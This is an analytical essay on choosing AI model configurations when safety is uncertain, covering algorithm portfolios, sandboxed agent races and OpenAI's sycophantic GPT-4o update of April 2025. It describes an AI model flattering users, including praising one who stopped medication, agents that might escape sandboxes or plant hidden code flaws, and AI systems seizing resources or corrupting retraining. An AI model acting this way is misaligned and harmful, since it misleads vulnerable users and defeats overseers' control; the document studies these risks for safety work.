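# Choosing among AI models and settings when their safety is uncertain

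## The choice and what it can cost

A company that develops AI models usually has several versions it could release. Models differ depending on the training data, the training method and the point in a training run at which they were saved, and each can run under many settings. The company has to choose among these options, usually knowing a good deal about how useful each one is and much less about what harm it might do. Computer science and statistics have well-tested methods for choosing among options of unknown quality, but most were developed for options that could at worst waste time or money. It isn't clear that these methods still work when one of the options could kill people.

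Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to businesses. Its current model is adequate, and its faults are familiar. The engineers have two possible replacements. Model A writes much better code and works for hours at a time with wide access to a customer's systems. Model B is a smaller improvement and has narrower access. The company can release A, release B, or keep the old model. A and B are the *candidates*, and the old model is the *fallback*, which is what the company uses if it accepts no candidate. A developer with a tolerable fallback can turn down every candidate, even when they look impressive.

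### What a configuration includes

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and running it means choosing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a temperature (how random the choice of each word is), a numerical precision, a limit on reasoning before the answer, and safeguards such as filters and monitors. A *configuration* is the model, its training method and all of these settings. A company with a single trained model may therefore have dozens of configurations to choose from.

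Settings can determine whether a model behaves safely. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to post antisemitic remarks after a software update. xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That explanation was convenient for xAI, and it leaves open whether another model would have followed the same instruction as far. Either way, the failure came from the combination of model and prompt.

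Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, a step known as quantization. This can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the quality of its text holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision, built from six small models, on text quality and on safety measures that included how often they refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, quality rose or stayed within two percentage points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points, and a tenth combination came close. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. The largest models tested had about seven billion parameters, so these results don't show how large the drops would be in frontier systems.

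The software around a model also affects its safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, meaning software that directs a model's work or divides it up. Two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate calls to the model, lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points. Under this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Some of this may be an artefact, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that question format alone moves scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. A score from one configuration is therefore poor evidence about another, though the figures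 don't establish that any model itself became more or less safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that work on the model alone cannot settle whether its output is safe. An email that asks the reader to click a link is ordinary business or a crime depending on the page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. They are writing mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends model-level safety measures where those work best. For somebody choosing a candidate, the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because a measure inside the model is still part of the configuration. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and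 Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering already assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather.

### Slow, poor and harmful candidates

A bad candidate may be slow, do its job poorly, or cause harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a choice between the two milder problems. Early in 2026, Claude Code ran at high reasoning effort by default, and some users waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default to medium, which its own tests had shown to be slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

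Choosing an AI system that is slow or does poor work is a mistake that is easy to undo. A user can stop a slow system and lose only the time spent waiting. A system that does poor work can do a little more harm, because somebody may have relied on that work before anyone noticed the problem, but the developer can prevent further harm by restoring the old setting.

Restoring the previous model or setting does not repair the harm its replacement has already caused. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty Grok update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the code, but people had already read the posts. Some harms cannot be repaired at all. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, reserves its closest tracking for risks whose harms would be immediate or infeasible to remedy.

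A developer tries to keep out harmful candidates with a safety check, such as a test, an audit or a review. The check can accept an unsafe candidate (a *false pass*) or reject a safe one (a *false rejection*). A company that used text quality as its safety check would have given false passes to the nine combinations that Kadadekar singled out, at least if it counted a ten-point fall in refusals as unsafe.

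Avoiding false passes is trivial if false rejections don't matter, because a check that rejects everything never lets an unsafe candidate through. Daniel Ziegler makes this point in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. His team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter to stop a story-writing model from introducing injuries, which stood in for a catastrophe. They measured how often the filter missed an injury and how much it reduced story quality. The reduction was small, but they had to measure it because the miss rate alone couldn't show whether the filter was useful.

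### The same candidates at different sizes of harm

In a numerical example of the company's choice, A is worth 10 over its whole time in service if nothing goes wrong, and B is worth 4. Both values are measured relative to the fallback, which is therefore worth 0. Either candidate can cause the same harm, of size H in the same units, with probability 1% for A and 0.01% for B. If a candidate causes the harm, its total value is −H. The expected value of A is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01H, or 9.9 − 0.01H. For B it is 0.9999 × 4 − 0.0001H, or about 4 − 0.0001H.

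| Size of harm, H | Value of A | Value of B | Fallback | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.99 | 0 | A |
| 1,000 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0 | B |
| 10,000 | −90.1 | 3.0 | 0 | B |
| 100,000 | −990.1 | −6.0 | 0 | Fallback |

A and B have equal value when 5.9 = 0.0099H, which gives an H of about 596. Above that, B is the better choice until H reaches about 40,000, where B's value falls to zero and the fallback becomes the best choice. The size of the harm can reverse the ranking by itself, since the candidates are the same in every row and the company knows both probabilities exactly.

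Real thresholds for serious harm fall on different sides of these lines. Let one unit be ten million dollars, so that A is worth a hundred million. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A billion dollars is an H of 100, and A wins. OpenAI set its bar for "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. At 200 billion H is 20,000 and B wins; at 500 billion H is 50,000 and the company should keep its old model. (OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

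The Californian row ought to make a reader uneasy. By this arithmetic, it is worth accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of a legally defined catastrophe in return for a hundred million dollars, and the people who bear the damage may not be the ones who collect the money. Refusing the trade by treating H as unlimited rules out every candidate with a probability above zero, including the fallback unless it is perfectly safe, which no model in service is known to be. A developer who refuses the trade therefore still has to say how small a probability it will tolerate, and then compare the candidates again on that basis.

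In practice, the company also has to estimate its probabilities. Suppose the true probability for B is 0.1%, ten times the estimate. The point where B overtakes A rises only slightly, from about 596 to about 656, but the point where the fallback overtakes B falls from 40,000 to about 4,000. Whether to release anything at all therefore depends heavily on the smallest probability in the problem, which is also the hardest to measure because telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes thousands of trials.

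The company can also alter a candidate instead of rejecting it, for example by adding monitoring. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. If monitoring reduced the value of A by a fifth and prevented nine in ten harms, the monitored version would be worth about 8 − 0.001H. It would beat A without monitoring, B and the fallback for any H between roughly 210 and 4,400. The monitored version uses the same trained model, but it needs its own check because it is a new configuration.

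### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them.) Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain. In a *high-stakes* setting, one action or a handful can be catastrophic.

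He gives the idea a mathematical form. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining can correct for a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to a well-aligned model, to the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows, so early mistakes matter less and less to the average. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, a million decisions allow an average loss of 0.01. If a single decision can cause a loss of 40,000, the same formula allows an average loss of 400 per decision, which gives no protection.

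Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple (convex) learning problems, but neural networks are not convex, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them. His assumption is also about the world as much as the model, because it requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own retraining or seize resources from people. Low-stakes settings can still be harmful, and he describes a world that gets worse through many small steps that people don't understand well enough to correct.

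When the stakes are low, a developer can reasonably treat release as part of the test. Something like that happened with Anthropic's default setting, which the company shipped and then changed back after hearing complaints. In Filan's interview, Ziegler accepts that recoverable failures may be tolerable at some low rate, but he wants a loss of human control over AI never to happen. When that is the risk, a developer needs evidence of safety before release.

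### Four questions to ask of any method

Whether a method of choosing still works when candidates may be harmful rather than just slow depends on how bad the worst candidate is, whether trying it is dangerous, how good the check is, and whether failures are correlated.

The damage from the worst candidate is limited if someone can stop it in time. If several solver programs race on one problem, a bad solver wastes only its share of the computing time. In the example above, the limit is H, and the answer depends on its value.

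Trying a candidate may be dangerous even if no customer uses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from deploying it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly starts with containment during research, in sandboxes that separate the model from outside systems. Suppose a trial of A carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of the harm. With an H of 10,000, the average loss from the trial would be 10, as much as A is worth when everything goes well.

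The value of a check depends on how often it accepts unsafe candidates, how often it rejects safe ones, and what share of the candidates are unsafe to begin with. Suppose one candidate in ten is unsafe, and the check catches nine in ten of the unsafe candidates but rejects one in twenty of the safe ones. About 1.2% of the candidates it accepts will be unsafe. That is excellent if the unsafe candidates are merely slow or poor, but if they could do irreparable harm, using the check may be worse than keeping the fallback. A candidate can also pass a long series of tests and still have a problem they missed. Anthropic spent several weeks testing an instruction that limited the length of its coding tool's answers, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released the instruction on April 16, 2026. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company withdrew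 the instruction four days after release.

Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together because they share a cause. Two checks that each miss one unsafe candidate in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If both miss the same candidates, they may still miss one in ten together, and the second check adds expense and false confidence. Faults in the candidates can also be correlated. Ten models trained on the same faulty data may all have the same fault, and testing an eleventh from that source would give the developer another chance of passing an unsafe model and very little chance of finding a safe one.

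## Algorithm portfolios, where the worst candidate is only slow

For about fifty years, computer scientists have studied how to choose among *solvers*, which are programs for hard search problems such as scheduling exams without clashes or checking whether software can crash. A solver may have to search a huge number of combinations, and its running time is hard to predict. Running several solvers, or one solver several times, often produces an answer much sooner than a single run.

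### Choosing a solver for each problem

*The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975) gave the problem of choosing among algorithms its standard form. Given a set of problems, a set of algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each problem, the task is to find a rule S that assigns an algorithm S(x) to every problem x so that performance is high. Nobody can know exactly how long an algorithm will take on a new problem without running it, so the rule has to rely on *features*, which are properties of the problem that are easy to measure, such as its size. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) quotes Rice's remark that finding good features is "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of algorithm selection.

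Always using the solver with the best average record can leave many problems unsolved that another solver could handle. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) compared seven solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It counted only problems that at least one of the seven could solve in 20 minutes. Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the randomly generated problems but only 13% of the industrial ones, while Eureka solved 40% of the random problems and 84% of the industrial ones. March_dl04 had the best record over the whole collection but failed on more than half of the industrial problems.

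### Racing, scheduling and predicting

*An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) applies an idea from finance to computing. Investors hold several assets so that they lose less when one falls, and a computer can likewise divide its time among several algorithms. The paper describes the resulting programs as "unequivocally preferable to any of the component algorithms". A portfolio can contain different algorithms or several copies of one randomized algorithm, which makes some of its choices by chance.

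The simplest way to use a portfolio is to start all the solvers at once and take the first answer. Another is to run them in turns on a schedule. In one study that Kotthoff describes, the best approach gave 90% of the time to the solver that looked most promising and divided the other 10% among the rest, in case the prediction was wrong. A program can also predict the best solver for each problem and run only that one. This saves the most computing time when the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, no other solver is running.

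SATzilla relied mainly on prediction, but it first ran two solvers briefly on every problem. On random problems, the first had five seconds and solved nearly half. The second had two seconds, and Xu and his co-authors chose it because its running times were almost unrelated to those of the first. If neither succeeded, SATzilla measured 48 features of the problem, estimated how long each of its main solvers would take, and ran the one with the shortest estimate. If it could not measure the features, it ran a backup solver, and if the chosen solver crashed, it tried the next best. SATzilla won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. Its designers argue that all portfolios work because different algorithms do well on different problems.

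Portfolios are now in routine use. Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner (2026), in *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection*, describe their use in SMT solvers. These solvers extend SAT to formulas about numbers and other data, and engineers use them to verify software. A typical portfolio runs copies of one solver with slightly different settings or random seeds, and the copies exchange facts they have derived. Only the fastest copy determines when the work ends, so each additional copy helps less than the last. Their system therefore splits the problem into parts for different workers, and has several workers race on the same part only when no untouched parts are left.

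*A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026) describes a plugin for Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a group of computers. The plugin uses Google's CP-SAT solver, which runs several complementary search strategies in parallel, to decide where to place the programs.

### One minute or a thousand

Suppose a randomized solver finishes a certain problem in 1 minute half the time and in 1,000 minutes otherwise. A single run takes (1 + 1,000)/2 = 500.5 minutes on average. Now start ten independent runs on one processor, which divides its time equally among them, and stop them all at the first answer. Each run goes at a tenth of its normal speed, so a lucky run finishes after 10 minutes. All ten runs are unlucky with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and in that case the first answer takes 10,000 minutes. The average is

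10 × 1,023/1,024 + 10,000 × 1/1,024 ≈ 19.8 minutes.

The worst case is longer than before, since ten unlucky runs sharing a processor take nearly a week, while a single unlucky run takes almost 17 hours. The average still falls because that outcome is rare. Two runs average 501.5 minutes, slightly more than one run. The best number is 13, which averages 14.6 minutes. Beyond that, the slowdown from sharing the processor outweighs the extra chance of a lucky run. A user who knew in advance that lucky runs take a minute could do better still by stopping every run after one minute and starting again with fresh random choices, which takes two minutes on average.

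The numbers are invented, but real solvers behave like this. Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a randomized solver many times on a single problem and found a heavy-tailed distribution of running times, in which extremely long runs are far more common than under a bell curve. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) had earlier reported that random restarts effectively eliminate the heavy tail.

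Portfolios can also change which solver is worth having, because when solvers run in parallel until one finishes, their fast runs matter much more than their slow ones. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, a 1997 conference paper put online in 2013, Gomes and Selman (2013) compared programs that fill a 20-by-20 grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. One program was more likely to finish very quickly but did worse than the other on longer searches. With two processors, the best portfolio was two copies of the steadier program. With five, including one or two copies of the erratic program lowered the average search time and slightly raised the risk, measured as the standard deviation. With twenty, the best portfolio was twenty copies of the erratic program, because at least one was very likely to finish quickly.

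### What the saving relies on

Stopping at the first answer makes sense only if the answer is right, or if a wrong one is easy to spot. A proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy to check by putting the values into the formula and seeing whether it comes out true. *parSAT* (2025) runs several search methods in parallel on formulas about floating-point numbers (the rounded numbers that computers calculate with), and its developers verified every solution it reported with a separate solver. The answer "no solution exists" is harder to check because there are no values to put in. If a bug made one of ten solvers wrongly give that answer first, a race without checks would accept it and ignore the nine sound solvers. Gomes and Selman avoid this problem by considering only algorithms that always answer correctly and vary randomly only in running time.

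The runs must also be independent. Suppose the long running time came from the problem itself, so that all ten runs were fast together or slow together. The answer would arrive after 10 minutes half the time and after 10,000 minutes the other half, for an average of 5,005 minutes, which is ten times the average for a single run. Gomes, Selman and colleagues give some reason to expect better. They found that with a little randomness in the search, some runs quickly solved problems that had looked very hard, so the difficulty depended partly on how the particular search interacted with the problem.

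Finally, a losing run must waste nothing but computing time. This is obviously true of a program that fills in grids, but it is the condition most likely to fail when the candidates are AI systems that can act.

### When a losing run can do harm

Suppose the ten candidates are AI agents with access to a customer's systems, all attempting the same task. Each is harmful with probability 5%, independently of the others, and a single harmful run causes harm before anyone can stop it. The probability that all ten are harmless is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of harm is about 40%. In general, with k candidates that are each harmful with probability h, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ. When this chance is small, it is close to k × h, so running two candidates carries nearly twice the risk of running one, and running three carries nearly three times the risk.

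If the agents' running times follow the same pattern as the solver's, the delay and the danger can be set side by side:

| Runs sharing the processor | Average wait, in minutes | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 501.5 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 161.1 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.8 | 40.1% |
| 13 | 14.6 | 48.7% |
| 20 | 20.0 | 64.2% |

The wait is long only if every run is slow, and each extra run makes that less likely. For the same reason, each extra run makes it less likely that every run is harmless, and a single harmful run is enough to hurt the customer. Increasing k therefore reduces delay but increases risk, and no choice of k avoids this trade-off.

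Whether ten runs are better than one depends on the size of the harm. Going from one run to ten saves about 481 minutes on average and adds 35 percentage points to the chance of harm. The single run is therefore better if the harm is worse for the customer than losing about 1,370 minutes, which is less than a day. Nearly all the harms that worry AI developers are worse than that.

The independence that made the ten runs fast also raised the chance that at least one agent was harmful from 5% to 40%. If the agents shared a single possible flaw, so that either all of them were harmful or none was, that chance would stay at 5% however many ran. This isn't necessarily safer, because ten harmful agents may do more damage than one. How much more depends on the danger function (the probability of catastrophe as a function of the share of deployed models that are unsafe). But a developer who picks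 very different candidates to get a fast answer should expect a higher chance that at least one is harmful, unless each candidate is individually less likely to be harmful.

In Gomes and Selman's experiment with the grids, the erratic program was the better choice for twenty processors because its bad runs did almost no harm. A developer who applied the same reasoning to AI agents would favour those with the best occasional results and ignore their worst runs, which are where the harm would occur.

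### When isolation restores the benefit

The developer can try to make the losing runs harmless again by running each agent in a sandbox, on a copy of the customer's files, and letting out only its finished answer. A harmful agent that loses the race then wastes only computing time, as a slow solver does.

Imperfect isolation still helps. Suppose one harmful run in a hundred gets through the barrier. The chance of harm per run falls from 5% to 0.05%, and for ten runs it is about 0.5%, a tenth of the risk of running a single agent without isolation. But that one-in-a-hundred rate would have to hold for harmful agents, and a barrier that stops ordinary faulty programs may not stop a capable agent looking for a way out. Some tests of AI agents have done damage outside the test. The agents must also be unable to influence one another. Solvers in a portfolio can safely exchange derived facts because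 those facts follow logically from the problem, but there is no such guarantee for a message from a harmful agent.

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect whoever uses the answer. If the agents write software, a harmful one might produce working code with a hidden flaw. When harmful agents are as fast as safe ones, the first agent to finish is harmful 5% of the time, the same as if the developer had run just one. But if harmful agents always finish first, perhaps because they skip precautions that take time, the first to finish is harmful whenever any of the ten is, which brings the chance back to 40%.

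The developer has to deal with this remaining risk by checking the answer. Checking a SAT solution is trivial, but nobody has a check for a large piece of software that is both easy and complete. Isolation therefore restores the full benefit of a portfolio when the barrier holds, the runs stay separate, and the developer can easily check the answer for harm as well as correctness. Tasks like finding a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify come close to meeting these conditions, but tasks that require the agent to act on live systems do not, because the actions are part of the answer.

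### Large portfolios overfit

A developer could also predict the best candidate for each task instead of running all ten, as SATzilla did. Only one candidate then acts at a time, so the chance of harm on any one task doesn't grow with the portfolio's size the way it does in a race. The size still matters because the developer has to learn from limited data which candidates to include and when to use each.

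Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, studied how far a method's average performance on its training problems can differ from its performance on new ones. A method *overfits* when it does well on the training problems and poorly on new ones. For a portfolio of κ settings and N training problems, they proved that the gap is at most of the order of

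H × √((d + κ)/N),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the largest possible value of the performance measure, and d measures the complexity of the selector, the rule that sends each problem to a setting. They also proved that in the worst case the gap can really be that large. If κ is much larger than d, going from 5 settings to 20 doubles the bound, and the developer needs four times as many training problems to bring it back down.

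Even a very simple selector doesn't avoid this, because κ stays in the formula when d is small. In the example from Balcan and her co-authors' proof, the selector only notes which of κ intervals a problem falls in and uses the setting for that interval. That rule is fixed, so the overfitting comes from choosing which settings go into the portfolio. For each interval, the developer can choose between two settings, one that solves a given training problem and one that does not. Across κ intervals, those choices can reproduce any pattern of successes and failures on κ training problems, including patterns that are pure chance.

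They also tested this on CPLEX, a commercial solver for optimisation problems, using problems about which bids to accept in an auction. They built portfolios from different values of a single CPLEX parameter and trained a selector to predict which value would need the least searching. With at most 1,000 training problems and portfolios of up to 20 values, results on new problems eventually got worse as the portfolio grew. With 200,000 training problems, results kept improving up to a portfolio of 10, the largest they tried with that much data, although the gap between training and test performance widened. Kotthoff reports a similar pattern in a different system. A portfolio of eight algorithms did better than a portfolio of two, which had less variety, and a portfolio of sixteen, which made the choice harder. Adding candidates can therefore help even when the selector is imperfect, but only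 while there is enough data to tell the candidates apart.

For solvers, overfitting only makes the search longer. Where the penalty can be severe, H is large, which weakens this guarantee just as a large possible loss weakened Christiano's. With 20 settings and 1,000 training problems, the square root is about 0.14, ignoring d and the constants, so if a single outcome can have a loss of 10,000, the bound allows an error of about 1,400. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 problems also has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the training data, in which case the selector would keep sending problems to the setting that has it.

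## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, chosen on good scores

A solver's running time measures almost exactly what its users care about, but chatbots have no equivalent measure, so developers choose among them partly by finding out which one users like. In April 2025 OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that did well with users and on the company's other tests. The update also made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the mistake, explains how the company made the choice.

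### How a candidate reached users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, engineers often tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. That model first learned from examples of ideal answers and then went through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

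OpenAI checked the finished candidate in four ways. Offline evaluations scored its answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who had another version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

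The A/B test also helped OpenAI choose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers created many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of that handful, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

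### Changes that looked good separately

HH combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased the sycophancy. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

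An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 1 point, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 1. An engineer who tests the two changes separately will find no preference for flattery.

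A developer only has to test the combination of changes it means to release, not every possible combination, which is usually impractical because ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways. The interaction between the changes may have caused the fault, but the fault reached users because none of OpenAI's tests of the combined model measured sycophancy.

Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI could distinguish between them by retraining the model without each change in turn, but Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level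 summaries of its fixes.

### Four days in April

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B tests were positive, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, included a rule against it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it.

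OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

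### Choosing by approval

User approval is a useful check for most faults because people dislike answers that are wrong or rude. But sycophancy increases approval, so an A/B test based on approval will tend to favour a sycophantic model. Users did prefer HH, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of that preference.

Adding candidates doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a candidate's appeal is the sum of its real quality and its flattery, and that these vary independently from one candidate to the next, each along a bell curve with the same spread. The most appealing of 5 candidates will on average be 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.82 above it in flattery. For the best of 20, both figures rise to 1.32. The wider search brings better quality and more flattery in equal measure. That is a good bargain if flattery is merely annoying, but a bad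 one if its harm grows faster than the benefit of the added quality. (Chance errors in the scores are a separate problem, and this example leaves them out.)

OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings from users twice, as a reward signal in training and as one of the measures in the A/B test. If those ratings made the model worse in training, a test that relied on them was unlikely to reveal the problem. Such failures are correlated, so agreement between the training signal and the test was weaker evidence for the update than it seemed.

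Earlier evidence suggested that approval could mislead. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often rated well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. Daily return, the other measure on which HH did well, was also ambiguous. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. But a developer can't assume that users who come back more often are better off.

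An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if the new model harmed all seven, the overall ratings would barely change.

### A warning without a number

The testers' unease was compatible with the good A/B results, because a model that flatters people can easily please customers while seeming wrong to experts. OpenAI nevertheless weighed the two against each other as if they conflicted.

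Suppose, using invented percentages, that 10% of candidates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers call 60% of the sycophantic candidates "off" but only 15% of the others. If testers call a candidate "off", the probability that it is sycophantic is about 31%. If 80% of sycophantic candidates would win their A/B tests, against 50% of the others, a win raises that probability to about 42%. Whenever flattery helps a candidate win, a win should make the developer more suspicious that the candidate is sycophantic.

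The warning may have been less vague than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the fault, which is a more serious mistake than failing to interpret a hunch.

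Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That mistake was harder to see on April 24. The candidate had passed the company's safety evaluations, and engineers had worked to make it better at science and coding. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and could restore the old version in about a day. A few employees' dislike of a chatbot's tone is also a weak reason to withhold a version its users prefer. Experts can misjudge what people want, too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was neutered and had forgotten their rapport, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

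A rule that let any tester block a launch would have stopped HH, but it would also stop good updates. Suppose five testers work independently, and each objects to a good candidate 10% of the time and to a bad one 50% of the time. If one objection blocks a launch, the company catches 97% of bad candidates but rejects 41% of good ones. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, it could lose about two good updates in the first year. If two testers must object, false rejections fall to 8%, but the company catches only 81% of bad candidates. Testers who share the same tastes would be less useful than these figures imply.

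It would be easier to let one objection delay a launch until somebody has tested the specific concern. Staff could have given HH a set of bad business plans and false beliefs and counted how often it endorsed them, which might have taken a few days. They would have needed a fixed standard for an acceptable answer, because HH could have looked better than it was if they had compared it with the model already in use.

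### What the rollback could repair

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG and which was itself sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the problem.

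Restoring GG also did not help people who had already acted on HH's answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The correction took only a few days, but Christiano's k, the number of decisions made before it, was very large. Georgetown Law describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot praised the user for "speaking your truth".

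Nobody has established how much lasting harm those four days caused. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but its investigation covered much more than the April update. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o and notes that the reported links don't prove causation. Some of the harm may have come from GG or earlier versions, in which case the rollback did not stop it.

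### The new launch rules

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

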